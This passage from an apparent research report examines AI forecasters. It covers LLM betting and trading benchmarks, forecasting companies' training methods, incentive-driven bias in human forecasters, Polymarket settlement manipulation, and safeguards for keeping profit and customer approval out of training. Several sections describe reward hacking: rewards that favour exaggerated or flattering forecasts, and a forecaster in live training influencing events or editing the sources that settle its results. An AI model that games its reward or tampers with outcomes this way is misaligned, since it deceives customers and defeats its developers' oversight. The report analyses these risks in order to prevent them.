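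Poor execution made the losses worse. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount, but never used it and accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match. Seven of the 25 runs included Kelly code that the model didn't use when it placed its bets. An ordinary program outside the model would apply the formula every time.

Wang and colleagues describe similar behavior in Prediction Arena, where six models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days and lost between 16% and 31%. The models often ignored instructions about risk. Only limits written into the program constrained them, such as a ban on putting more than 15% of the account into one market.

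*KellyBench* doesn't show whether training on wealth would help, because Grady and colleagues only tested existing models. But they supply three earlier seasons for training, so a developer could easily try it. The matches are over, so a model trained this way couldn't earn more by influencing them, but it could learn to use results it remembered. In one run, GPT-5.4 recalled that Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, then said it had to rely on its statistical model instead. Training on wealth would reward a model more for betting on the remembered score.

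People also found the task hard. A specialist with two years' experience with soccer models spent a week building a system that made 5.1% on 39 bets. The system had a 38% chance of losing money over the season, according to its own probabilities.

### How much a trading record can prove

Profits are a noisy measure of skill. Suppose a forecaster pays 50 cents for one contract on each of many unrelated events, and each contract is really worth 52 cents. The result of a single bet typically differs from the average by about 50 cents, so the forecaster needs about 2,500 bets for the expected profit to be twice the typical variation due to luck. With 129 bets, the number of markets in the live Kalshi trial, the forecaster would need an advantage of about 9 cents per contract to match that ratio.

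Most published trading records are too short to show whether accurate forecasters make money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) notes that leaderboards usually cover hours or days. It follows two large groups of agents over six months, including 3,505 accounts that traded users' own money for 21 days, and finds no sign that either group could predict the direction of prices. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) finds that even a year of trading isn't enough to tell most models apart if each is run only once. In its tests, no agent made a statistically significant profit beyond what its exposure to the stock market would explain, and a simple trend-following rule earned more than every agent.

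The choice of test period and shares can also make a strategy look better than it is. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) retested strategies that had looked profitable in short studies. Their advantage disappeared once the tests excluded future information and stopped favoring companies that had survived. This is another reason to be cautious about results such as Trading-R1's.

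Traders are also more likely to publish their successes than their failures. If 100 traders with no skill and no trading costs each kept a long record, two or three would probably have profits more than two standard errors above zero. If only those traders published their results, readers would see only impressive records. The winnings that founders of forecasting companies report have the same problem.

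The case for a separate decision layer is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular trading system will keep making money. The profit formula doesn't depend on a lucky month, and the test on archived forecasts covers thousands of events. But none of these studies compares a forecaster trained on profit with a copy trained on accuracy, using the same decision layer for both. Until one does, a trading firm could reasonably suspect that training on profit would earn it more.

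## What customers and companies ask of AI forecasters

Training a forecaster on profit is an obvious experiment for a trading firm, and a company that sells forecasts could train one on its customers' results. FutureSearch, Mantic, Preseen and Lightning Rod Labs sell AI forecasts or the models that make them, and the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates has built its own forecaster. None of the five has publicly described training a forecaster on profit or customer outcomes, but all of them face demands for more than a good Brier score.

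### What the companies sell

FutureSearch sells research and forecasts by the question. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Alexander (2026) describes paying the company $8 to estimate the probability that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. Five minutes later the system returned 7%, with reasons and 212 sources. It also offered follow-up forecasts, such as a ranking of nasal sprays, vaccines and air cleaning by their likely impact. Preseen's system gave 8.8% for the same question, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

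FutureSearch also publishes a program that looks for mispriced contracts on Kalshi. For each question, six research agents gather evidence, including the best case for "yes" and the best case for "no". Gemini then makes one forecast and Claude Opus makes two, and the program reports the median. This costs about 60 cents a question. In a run of 153 questions in February 2026, the program and the market disagreed most over whether SpaceX would make more than 12 launches that month, which the market put at 6% and the program at 45%. FutureSearch advises users to read the research when they see a gap like this, and presents that research as part of the product's value.

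Mantic, a London company, aims at larger customers. According to UKTN's *AI startup that predicts world events emerges from stealth* (2025), it wants to forecast events such as supply chain disruptions and geopolitical shocks for businesses and governments. Its sample question was whether Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz before 2027. Mantic advertises its tournament results. In Fall 2025 its system beat the community forecast and most professional forecasters in the Metaculus Cup, using models Mantic had not yet fine-tuned.

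Preseen answers questions on public web pages and cites its tournament results. De Neufville reports that Preseen came third in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. For one tournament question, its agent read election results in Amharic from files published by Ethiopia's election board. Lightning Rod Labs offers a forecaster called Foresight AI and builds custom models. It has advertised accuracy and simulated trading profits.

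Bridgewater sells investment returns. Basak (2024), in *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*, reported that more than half a dozen clients had put almost $2 billion into a fund that would rely mainly on machine learning. The firm's AI group describes its forecaster in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). Ten agents search the news and forecast independently, then a supervising agent looks for disagreements among them and runs further searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor is highly confident in its revision, and otherwise uses the average of the agents' forecasts. On ForecastBench, the system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

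### The founders' trading claims

The most striking advertisements are about money. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander attributes the claim to Preseen and calls it a 100,000-fold gain, although the dollar figures give about 57,000. Either way, the balance would have had to double roughly every two weeks. Growth that fast requires repeatedly staking a large share of the balance, with the same risk of ruin as full Kelly betting, so a single success is weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts were.

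Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which balances bets on rising shares against bets on falling ones. Alexander concedes this could be luck but believes both founders.

FutureSearch, which Alexander names as a company that claims to beat the stock market, gives a similar figure. Its paper *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* describes how it forecast the finances of every S&P 500 company on 5 August 2025, then built a paper portfolio that bet on the most undervalued shares and against the most overvalued. By May 2026 the portfolio had an annualized alpha of 21%, meaning return beyond what its exposure to the market would explain.

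FutureSearch also reports a Sharpe ratio of 3.1. This is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return typically varies. If the ratio is annual, nine months of such returns put that average about 2.7 standard errors above zero. That would be fairly strong evidence of skill if traders published their failures as readily as their successes. FutureSearch no longer actively updates the tool behind these forecasts.

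Both claims could be true without anyone having trained a model on profit. FutureSearch attributes its result to agents it tuned for accuracy on research and forecasting benchmarks.

### What the companies disclose about training

| Company | Disclosed method | What the method optimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Mantic | Reinforcement learning on about 10,000 resolved questions | Brier score |
| Lightning Rod Labs | Preference training, then reinforcement learning on resolved questions | Closeness to the result, then Brier and other proper scores |
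| FutureSearch | General-purpose models in a set research procedure | Accuracy on benchmarks |
| Bridgewater (2025) | General-purpose models with search, averaging and a statistical correction | Brier score, used to compare designs |
| Bridgewater (2026) | Fine-tuned model that reconciles related forecasts | Brier score, consistency and closeness to the first forecasts |
| Preseen | None known | Unknown |

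A company's silence about training isn't evidence of whether it rewards accuracy or profit. Training methods are trade secrets in both cases, and a company that only adds search tools to someone else's model may have no training to disclose.

Some disclosed methods don't reward honest forecasts, even though they use only forecasts and results. On the Lightning Rod Labs website, Turtel and colleagues describe an early method in which a model writes two answers to a question and then learns to prefer the one whose probability was closer to the result. This improved the accuracy of two 14-billion-parameter models by 7% to 10%. But the method ignores how much closer the better answer was, so it favors exaggerated forecasts. If the true chance is 0.3, a forecast of 0.1 beats an honest 0.3 whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 70% of the time. The company avoided this problem when it later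 used the Brier score as a reward.

Bridgewater's method, described in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), aims to make forecasts consistent as well as accurate. AI forecasters often contradict themselves. For example, a system may give a candidate a better chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. The researchers had Claude write questions related to each original question, and a GPT-5.1 forecaster answered them all. They then trained a smaller model to read the questions, answers and reasoning together and revise the probabilities.

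The training penalty gives about equal weight to the Brier score, contradictions, and movement away from the first forecasts. On new questions, the revised forecasts had a Brier score of 0.138, down from 0.152, and contradictions fell by 82% to 90%.

The penalty for contradictions doesn't discourage honesty, because true probabilities never contradict each other, but the penalty for moving away from the first forecast does. If the first forecast was 0.5, the true chance is 0.3, and the penalty for moving has the same weight as the Brier score, the model does best by answering 0.4. Still, nothing in the training depends on whether a forecast made money or pleased a customer.

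Bridgewater's *AIA Labs*, which describes the firm's AI group, comes closest to describing training AI forecasters for profit. Bridgewater writes that every trade "provides feedback" and that it is building systems that learn continuously from their live performance. This could mean retraining on recent events with a reward for accuracy or rewarding profit, but Bridgewater doesn't specify which.

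The difference matters because the group's systems manage billions of dollars, enough to move some prices. A trader this large can influence the result, even though Bridgewater calls markets a test that AI systems can't hack.

Profit can also guide development without being used as a reward. FutureSearch planned to track a play-money portfolio as a "hard benchmark for accuracy" and to improve the forecaster if the portfolio lost money. Play money doesn't move prices, so this carries little risk of rewarding influence. The benchmark could still mislead the company, because a less accurate forecaster sometimes earns more.

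### Customers, traders and researchers

Customers pay for forecasts to help them make better decisions. De Neufville argues that decision makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome, and that they also need to know why the outcome is likely, what would change that, and how the alternatives compare. These needs create demand for explanations and for forecasts of what would happen under different choices. A company can supply both without changing how it rewards its AI forecaster, but customers will judge the company partly on things that a Brier score doesn't measure.

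Traders use forecasts to make a profit. Bridgewater says in *Artificial Intelligence* that its AI group's goal is to use AI to "generate returns in the market". The most accurate forecaster isn't always the most valuable for that purpose. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, Alur and colleagues found that their forecaster was less accurate than the market prices, but that combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone.

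If the market's price is typically wrong by 0.10 and the forecaster by 0.12, and their errors are unrelated, the average of the two is typically wrong by only about 0.08. A forecaster that copied the market would be more accurate than this one but would add nothing. A trading firm therefore has a reason to reward a model for differing from the market in useful ways, which an ordinary Brier score doesn't do.

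Researchers gain recognition by showing that their work has practical value. Alur and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks include questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings, which they consider irrelevant to policy or economics. Yuan and colleagues justify their work on contradictions by arguing that forecasts are most valuable "insofar as they inform decisions". Mantic's account of its training, published by Thinking Machines, opens with the hope of improving decisions in business and government.

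So far these researchers have responded by choosing more relevant questions and making forecasts easier to use. Mantic lists its next steps as larger models, more kinds of questions, harder questions and search during training, none of which requires rewarding a model for usefulness.

### Questions that are hard to score

The pressure to reward usefulness should be strongest where customers want answers that a developer can't score. One example is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an event if something else happens first. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer these. Customers can use them directly in making decisions, for example by asking whether a change in police funding would affect crime.

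Conditional forecasts are also harder to learn from, because they can be scored only if their conditions come true. If each condition has a 10% chance, 1,000 questions yield about 100 scores. Some conditions never resolve. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* includes a question about when the US will lift a restriction if the reason for it was a genuine risk of foreign access. The answer gives forecasts with and without that condition, but the officials' real motive may never become public.

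Live training on conditional forecasts can reward a forecaster for misleading its customer. Suppose a company will adopt whichever of two plans the forecaster rates more likely to succeed. Plan A's true chance of success is 50% and plan B's is 10%. If the forecaster is honest, the company adopts plan A, and the average Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster rates plan A at 5% and plan B at 10%, the company adopts plan B, and the average penalty falls to 0.09, because the company never tries plan A and so the false forecast for it is never scored.

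Training on past decisions avoids this problem, but it still doesn't reveal how the rejected plan would have turned out.

Models that forecast ordinary events well don't necessarily do well on conditional questions. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. The experts Alexander interviewed think AI is still behind the best human forecasters on these questions, but they expect gradual improvement. They are working on a new benchmark.

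Causal questions are harder still, because a correct conditional forecast can mislead readers about what causes what. Alexander gives the example of whether a Democratic victory would harm the economy. Voters may turn against the party in power because the economy is already weak, and the economy may then stay weak whoever wins.

Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before the election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if the economy is weak and 40% if it is strong. Whoever wins, the chance of a weak economy the next year is 70% if the economy was weak before the election and 20% if it was strong. The correct forecasts are then a 53% chance of a weak economy if the opposition wins and about 33% if it loses, even though the election result has no effect on the economy.

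Forecasting separately for weak and strong economies removes the false effect. The experts suggested adding many such background factors. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for human forecasters but manageable for an AI. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but knows of no studies of how well it works. The method also fails if the forecaster leaves out an important factor.

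The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times, so they can compare the results of both choices. This gives a causal forecast a correct answer, which a proper scoring rule can reward. The institute is using the game to measure how much worse AI does on causal questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander sees no obvious reason for that gap to differ in the real world, but nobody has shown that it is the same. A model could also do well on these questions by learning the game's rules, which are much simpler than those of an economy.

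Long-range questions usually resolve too late to help with training. A developer who wanted to train on Alexander's question about colds would have to wait until 2040. Even then there might be no clear answer because, according to FutureSearch's system, the US doesn't routinely measure how many colds people catch.

Success on short-range questions may not carry over to other questions. Alexander notes that leading human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it then solved one.

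### Substitutes for a result

When there is no result to score, developers need another way to tell good answers from bad ones. Customer ratings are tempting because they arrive within minutes. A customer can judge which report is clearer and has more sources, but not whether 7% or 8.8% is the better forecast for colds in 2040. Training on those ratings would be an effect reward that favors convincing reports.

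Rubric grades are safer because a judge can check the evidence, but nobody can test whether higher grades lead to better forecasts on causal or long-range questions. A developer could test the rubric on ordinary questions and hope that it works equally well on these, but the institute's results on conditional questions give some reason to doubt that it would.

Agreement between forecasters is another possible signal. The three answers to the question about colds were close, but the forecasters may have relied on similar evidence and made the same mistake. Training a model to agree with superforecasters would also have taught it to underestimate AI progress.

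Checking forecasts for contradictions doesn't require results or a judge's opinion, but it can't identify forecasts that agree with each other and are still wrong. When Yuan and colleagues asked an untrained language model to reconcile the forecasts, it removed every contradiction they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. Their own method worked better partly because it was also trained on real results.

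### Why companies still reward accuracy

Companies have strong commercial reasons to stay accurate on questions that resolve soon. Tournament results are public, and rivals answer the same questions, so a company can't use good explanations to hide poor forecasts. Mantic, Preseen and Bridgewater rely on such results to attract attention. Customers can also compare companies easily, as Alexander did with the question about colds.

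Companies with many customers need honest probabilities, since a forecaster tuned to avoid the errors that hurt one customer most may mislead another. Traders need them to decide how much to bet.

Bridgewater's forecaster shows how rewarding approval can conflict with these needs. Alur and colleagues found that language models are too cautious, often answering about 0.6 when the evidence supports 0.85, probably because developers trained them on human ratings. Bridgewater, which had a commercial reason to correct this, multiplies the logarithm of the odds by about 1.73, which turns 0.6 into 0.67 and 0.85 into 0.95. On one set of ForecastBench questions, the correction improved the Brier score of the averaged forecasts from 0.114 to 0.108.

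Accuracy may become a weaker selling point as more systems achieve it. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialized forecasters. If customers can get equally good probabilities from a chatbot they already use, forecasting companies will have to compete on explanations, advice and answers to conditional questions. Tournaments rarely test these, so a company could reward its model for pleasing customers without losing its place on the leaderboard.

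## Human forecasters paid for something other than accuracy

Weather forecasters, stock analysts and economists sold forecasts long before AI companies did, and their employers also wanted more than accuracy. Researchers have checked many of these forecasts, and the results give some idea of how pay and customer approval can distort them. Prediction markets are a more extreme case, because some people who bet on an outcome have tried to change it.

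### Rain forecasts and their viewers

In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) checked 169,163 forecasts for 42 US locations over 14 months. The channel's same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but its lower ones greatly overstated the chance of rain. When it gave a 20% chance for the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. A builder who can pay $10 to prevent $100 of rain damage would act on a 20% forecast and waste an average of $4.50 each time.

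*The Weatherman Is Not a Moron* (2012) gives the statistician Nate Silver's commercial explanation for exaggerated rain forecasts. Viewers blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic, but they don't mind an unexpectedly sunny day. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, told Silver that with unbiased rain forecasts "we'd probably be in trouble". Silver calls the exaggeration deliberate in a passage from his book that a reader posted on Econlib (2014).

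Bickel and Kim, who also consulted Rose, suggest a technical cause. The channel's forecasters changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the probabilities to fit. The program counted any probability up to 29% as dry and seems to have treated all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent. Both explanations could be true, since a company has little reason to fix a tool whose errors its viewers don't mind.

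The channel's avoidance of 50%, which made its forecasts worse, is better evidence of a deliberate choice. Of its 16,815 forecasts for eight days ahead, 4,082 gave a 60% chance of rain and only 95 gave 50%. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) say in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* that the channel did this on purpose because it thought users would take 50% to mean that it didn't know.

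The 2011 study covered 12.8 million forecasts for 734 US weather stations, including forecasts from the government's National Weather Service. The table compares next-day forecasts. Skill is the percentage by which the forecasts' Brier score improves on the score from always forecasting the average frequency of rain.

| Forecaster and period | Months | Average forecast | Frequency of rain | Skill |
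|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Channel, 2004–06 | October–March | 22.9% | 21.5% | 39% |
| Weather Channel, 2004–06 | April–September | 26.2% | 19.8% | 19% |
| Weather Channel, 2008–10 | October–March | 24.8% | 21.6% | 42% |
| Weather Channel, 2008–10 | April–September | 22.5% | 21.8% | 33% |
| Weather Service, 2008–10 | October–March | 20.1% | 21.8% | 47% |
| Weather Service, 2008–10 | April–September | 18.9% | 22.0% | 36% |

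The government forecasts were more skillful, although in much of the country they had the advantage of a slightly shorter lead time. They were also more skillful in the Northeast, where both forecasters covered the same hours.

But the government forecasts were also biased, towards dry weather, and most of their probabilities were not well calibrated. Part of the dry bias probably arose because the service usually left out chances of 10% and the researchers counted a missing number as zero. An earlier paper, *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997), compared about a year of government and media forecasts in Oklahoma City and found no clear winner.

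### Stock analysts and optimism

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, often for brokerage houses that profit when investors buy shares. In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Hong and Kubik followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 houses from 1983 to 2000. They had no data on pay, so they tracked moves into and out of the ten most prestigious houses, where salaries were much higher.

Both accuracy and optimism helped an analyst's career. Extremely accurate analysts were 52% more likely than others to move up to a top brokerage house, and extremely inaccurate ones were 62% more likely to move down from one. After controlling for accuracy, Hong and Kubik found that the most optimistic tenth of analysts, measured against the consensus, were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Under 3% of experienced analysts moved up each year, and optimism added about 2.5 percentage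 points to that chance.

Hong and Kubik think the houses valued optimists for helping to promote shares, which brought in trading commissions and investment-banking business. Consistent with this, accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more in decisions about analysts who covered shares their own house had recently brought to market. Accuracy also seems to have mattered less during the stock boom of the late 1990s. But the statistical evidence for both differences is fairly weak.

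Ke and Yu (2006) report evidence that analysts also bias earnings forecasts to please the managers of the companies they cover, in the hope of better access to private information. Their results held whether or not the analyst's employer had an investment-banking business.

Analysts also sometimes forecast too low on purpose. *Analyst Forecast Consistency* finds that they do this to make their errors more consistent, and that analysts with consistent errors are less likely to be demoted. If an analyst is always 5 cents too low, an informed reader can add 5 cents and get the right answer. Forecasts that miss unpredictably by up to 3 cents in either direction are more accurate as published but less useful to that reader, who can't correct them. The benefits of consistency were greater where institutional investors had a larger presence. Rewarding this kind of usefulness helped readers who knew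 about the bias, but the low forecasts misled readers who took them literally.

### Economists who gain by standing out

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) shows how forecasters with identical beliefs can publish different forecasts. In its model, regular customers follow each forecaster's accuracy closely, but occasional customers go to whoever did best in the last period, which gives forecasters a reason to stand out.

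Suppose ten economists agree that growth next year has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 30% chance of being 3% and a 20% chance of being 1%. Those who name the right figure share a prize. If all ten say 2%, each can expect 5% of the prize, but anyone who switched to 3% could expect 30%. Once five say 2%, three say 3% and two say 1%, each can expect 10% and no one gains by switching. The spread of published forecasts then matches those probabilities, although half the economists have named a figure they think is less likely than 2%.

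In a 1997 version of the study, Laster and colleagues tested the model on 20 years of forecasts of US economic growth from the Blue Chip survey. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly strayed far from it. As the model predicts, how far they strayed varied by industry, and those whose pay depended most on publicity strayed furthest. In the example, too, the average of the ten forecasts is 2.1%, the same as the average growth that the economists expect. A customer who reads only one forecaster doesn't get the benefit of averaging.

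A prize for the best forecaster can therefore encourage dishonesty even when the judges measure only accuracy. The same problem could arise if an AI developer tested many versions of a forecaster on a few questions and kept the one with the best score, since a version that makes bold forecasts has a better chance of coming first by luck.

Other researchers explain economists' errors without assuming they are strategic. *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) finds that individual forecasters typically overreact to news. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* finds that people who don't call themselves professional forecasters also revise their forecasts too much, though they presumably have less to gain from publicity. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* proposes that forecasters simply consider errors in one direction worse than errors in the other, as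 a weather channel might. None of these explanations directly accounts for the differences between industries, but they make it harder to infer a motive from a biased forecast.

Career incentives can also discourage bold forecasts. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for straying from the consensus, after controlling for accuracy. Whether forecasters exaggerate or copy others depends on what their employers and customers reward.

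### Bettors who change the result

A bettor can profit by changing the event or the measurement that settles the bet. Recent cases on Polymarket appear to include both.

In February 2026 Polymarket launched a bet on whether the price of Bitcoin would be higher or lower after five minutes. Unchained explains that the bet settles on an average of prices from major exchanges, so a trader can win by moving that average in the final seconds. Suppose a trader stands to collect $10,000 if the price ends higher, and it is just below the starting level. Buying enough Bitcoin to push the price above that level would be worthwhile even if the trader lost several hundred dollars on the purchase.

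Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found signs of this in about 16,000 of these contracts over two months. Bitcoin trading jumped just before the bets settled, and the price then tended to reverse. When a bet's price about ten seconds before the end implied a 40% to 60% chance of a rise, the typical jump in trading was nearly four times as large as for all other bets. Manipulation would produce this pattern, because a small push to the Bitcoin price can change the result only when it is close.

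Press reports give different figures for the money involved. *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (Heid, 2026) reports that about $1.28 million moved from ordinary users to more sophisticated traders, while Unchained reports that a small group may have made $8.2 million.

The other case concerns a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris. Polymarket users twice won bets on unexpected temperature spikes there in April 2026, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. France's weather agency filed a complaint alleging tampering with the airport's automated measuring system. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that police were investigating and that one trader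 had made thousands of dollars. Nobody had yet proved who caused the spikes or how.

If the suspicion is right, the bettor changed the recorded answer without changing the weather. A forecaster in live training could do something similar by editing the website that supplies its results.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison is most convincing for gradual bias. A brokerage house that promotes optimists will publish optimistic forecasts even if nobody there wants to mislead investors. The study by Hong and Kubik can't show whether analysts became more optimistic to advance their careers or whether natural optimists were simply more successful. The difference hardly matters for training a model, because GRPO reinforces whichever answers receive the most reward, whether or not the model intends to increase its reward. Similarly, models trained to win over an audience made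 more false claims, although nobody rewarded falsehood.

The comparison is weaker for tampering with events. The bettors already wanted money and understood how the bets settled. An AI forecaster trained for accuracy on old questions has never gained anything by changing an event, although it may have picked up human motives from the text it first learned to imitate.

People also have reasons for restraint that a training reward may leave out. An analyst can lose a reputation built over decades, and a bettor who interferes with a sensor risks prosecution. A model in training risks only a lower reward, although it may have learned some honesty from earlier training. Training also rewards the model on thousands of questions, while an analyst changes jobs only a few times, so even a small bonus for pleasing customers could affect a model more than a person.

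The human record also includes no clean test of paying forecasters for accuracy alone. Government meteorologists come closest among these cases, but they too have careers to protect and a public to satisfy, and their forecasts were still biased.

### What reduced the bias

Publishing forecasters' errors may have helped somewhat. After the 2008 study, the Weather Channel's next-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain by 0.7 percentage points in the warmer months, down from 6.4, and by 3.2 points in the colder months, up from 1.4. The 2008 study and the later one covered different places, so they don't show that publication caused either change. In 2010 the channel was still avoiding forecasts of a 50% chance of rain, a practice the 2008 study had criticized. Publishing errors may do less to change a policy that a company has chosen for its customers.

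Some evidence also supports separating forecasting from sales. The government's rain forecasts were more skillful than the Weather Channel's, and analysts' accuracy mattered less when their employers had shares to promote. But Ke and Yu's results suggest that separating analysts from investment bankers would not be enough, because analysts would still want favors from the companies they cover.

The clearest improvement came from making the result harder to influence. Dai and colleagues found that the signs of manipulation were largely absent from Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin bets. A longer bet gives the price more time to move well away from its starting level, so a last-second push is less likely to change the result. This removes much of the profit from manipulation, and nobody has to judge the bettors' motives.

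Weather bets need a similar protection for their measurements, because if a bet depends on a single thermometer, a bettor could win by changing its reading. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reports that Kalshi will settle some of its weather bets using data from The Weather Company, whose Weather Channel app will display Kalshi's probabilities. Trading in Kalshi's climate and weather bets is on pace to reach $1.1 billion a year.

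## Keeping usefulness out of training in practice

Accuracy-only training depends on people following a rule that their colleagues in sales or trading would often gain from bending. A developer can keep the Brier score as the only stated reward and still produce a forecaster shaped by profit or approval. The table lists five ways this can happen and how each affects the safeguard's two conditions, a strictly proper score and no feedback from the effects of deployed answers.

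| Route | Breaks the proper score? | Lets effects feed back? |
|---|---|---|
| The base model learned from human approval and agent tasks | Not during forecasting training, but earlier | Not during forecasting training, but earlier |
| The company picks versions, prompts or mixtures by profit | Yes | Only if live forecasts or trades can move events or prices |
| The company picks training questions for their commercial value | No, unless the choice depends on the results | No |
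| Customer feedback enters later fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Deployed forecasts change events that become training data | No | Yes, if the results reward or select the model that made the forecasts |

### What the base model already learned

Developers rarely train a forecaster from scratch. Mantic started from gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had probably trained with rewards for human approval and completed tasks. The model's full training history therefore probably violates both conditions, even though Mantic's own training stage complied with them.

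A company could avoid some of this problem by starting with a model trained only to predict text, which has never been rewarded for pleasing people. Such a model may still imitate human motives. It would also be worse at following instructions, so the company would have to teach it the forecasting format from examples. Training it on the same questions as a model that had already been rewarded for pleasing people would show how much those earlier rewards matter.

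### Choosing the most profitable forecaster

Profit can also influence a company's choices after training, such as which version to keep, which prompt to use or how to combine several models. Under the betting rule in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026), a trader buys more contracts the further a forecast is from the market price. If several forecasters are equally accurate and trading losses are small, the one whose forecasts are furthest from the price therefore earns the most.

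Suppose every contract costs 50 cents. Half the events have a true chance of 0.6 and the other half have a true chance of 0.4.

| Forecaster | Forecast when the chance is 0.6 | Forecast when the chance is 0.4 | Average Brier score | Average profit per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the market | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | $0.00 |
| Exaggerates half the time | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 | $0.02 |
| Always exaggerates | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.25 | $0.04 |
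| Gives the true chance | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | $0.02 |

The first three are equally accurate, but a company that compared their profits would choose the one that always exaggerates. It would even prefer that forecaster to the last one, which is more accurate.

The company would have some reason to choose the exaggerating forecaster, which, unlike the one that copies the market, can tell the two kinds of event apart. But the company could make the same profit with honest forecasts by recalibrating 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4, then having the decision layer double the stakes.

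Forecasters that stray from the price can also come out ahead by luck. Suppose the price of 50 cents is exactly right, so nobody has an advantage. Over 100 bets, a forecaster that always strays by 5 points will typically finish about 50 cents up or down, and one that always strays by 20 points about $2 up or down. If the company tests many versions, the most profitable will probably be one that strays a lot.

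Choosing the most profitable of eight versions of a model gives it little guidance, no more than the answers to three yes-or-no questions. But if a company makes eight variants of the winner every week and again keeps the most profitable, it is slowly training the model for profit without writing a profit reward. Choosing prompts this way has a similar effect, even though the model's weights never change.

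### Choosing the questions

A company that sells forecasts to insurers will want to train its model on questions about floods rather than chess ratings. This breaks neither condition. Honest forecasts still earn the best score on each question, and the model gets more practice on the events its customers care about.

The trouble starts when the choice depends on how the questions resolved. Suppose a company trains on cases that customers complained about, and they complain mostly about floods they weren't warned of. If the training set includes every flood but only half of the days without one, a true chance of 0.3 becomes

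0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.46

The Brier score is still strictly proper, but training on it now leads the model to answer 46%. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody curate the training data adversarially, and warn that someone could steer a predictor through its data without changing the reward. In the flood example, the data misleads the model even though nobody intended it to.

### Customer feedback after training

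A product team might fine-tune an accurate forecaster on reports that customers liked, just to improve the writing. This creates an effect reward even though the team never defined a reward. Suppose half of the model's reports sound confident and half sound cautious, and customers approve of 60% of the confident ones and 40% of the cautious ones. If the team trains the model to imitate only the approved reports, the confident share rises to 60% after one round, 69% after two and 77% after three.

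A safer design trains a second model to write the explanations and leaves the forecaster unchanged. The second model may still learn to invent details that customers like, but it can't change the probability, and a reviewer can compare its text with the forecaster's evidence.

### Training on events that forecasts changed

A model trained on events that an earlier forecast changed can learn the wrong probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of flooding whenever heavy rain is due. Residents respond by clearing the drains, and floods follow only 20% of the time. A later model trained on these records may predict a 20% chance of flooding when heavy rain is due. If residents see that forecast, they don't clear the drains, and the chance of flooding goes back to 70%.

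The records therefore need to include the published forecast, so that the later model can learn the chance of a flood with and without a warning. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which forecasts change outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Xu and colleagues list methods for handling this feedback as future research, so developers probably can't rely on a standard solution yet.

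### A rule that a company could follow

Before deploying a forecaster, the company would freeze its weights, prompt, tools and any formula for combining models. It would also record a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. Any later change would create a new forecaster, which would have to pass the same checks.

Costs, stakes and customer preferences would go in a separate decision layer. Raven-Agent, a trading system that Wang and colleagues built, shows that this is practical. Its users can replace the forecaster without changing the trading rules. The system stores each probability with the side it chose, a confidence level and a short reason. Under the rule, developers could use trading results to improve the decision layer but not the forecaster.

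The company would also keep a list of every reward term and selection criterion, including penalties for bad formatting, filters on training questions, and the measures used to choose prompts and saved versions. The list would have to include discarded versions too, because otherwise nobody could tell how many the company had tried before choosing one.

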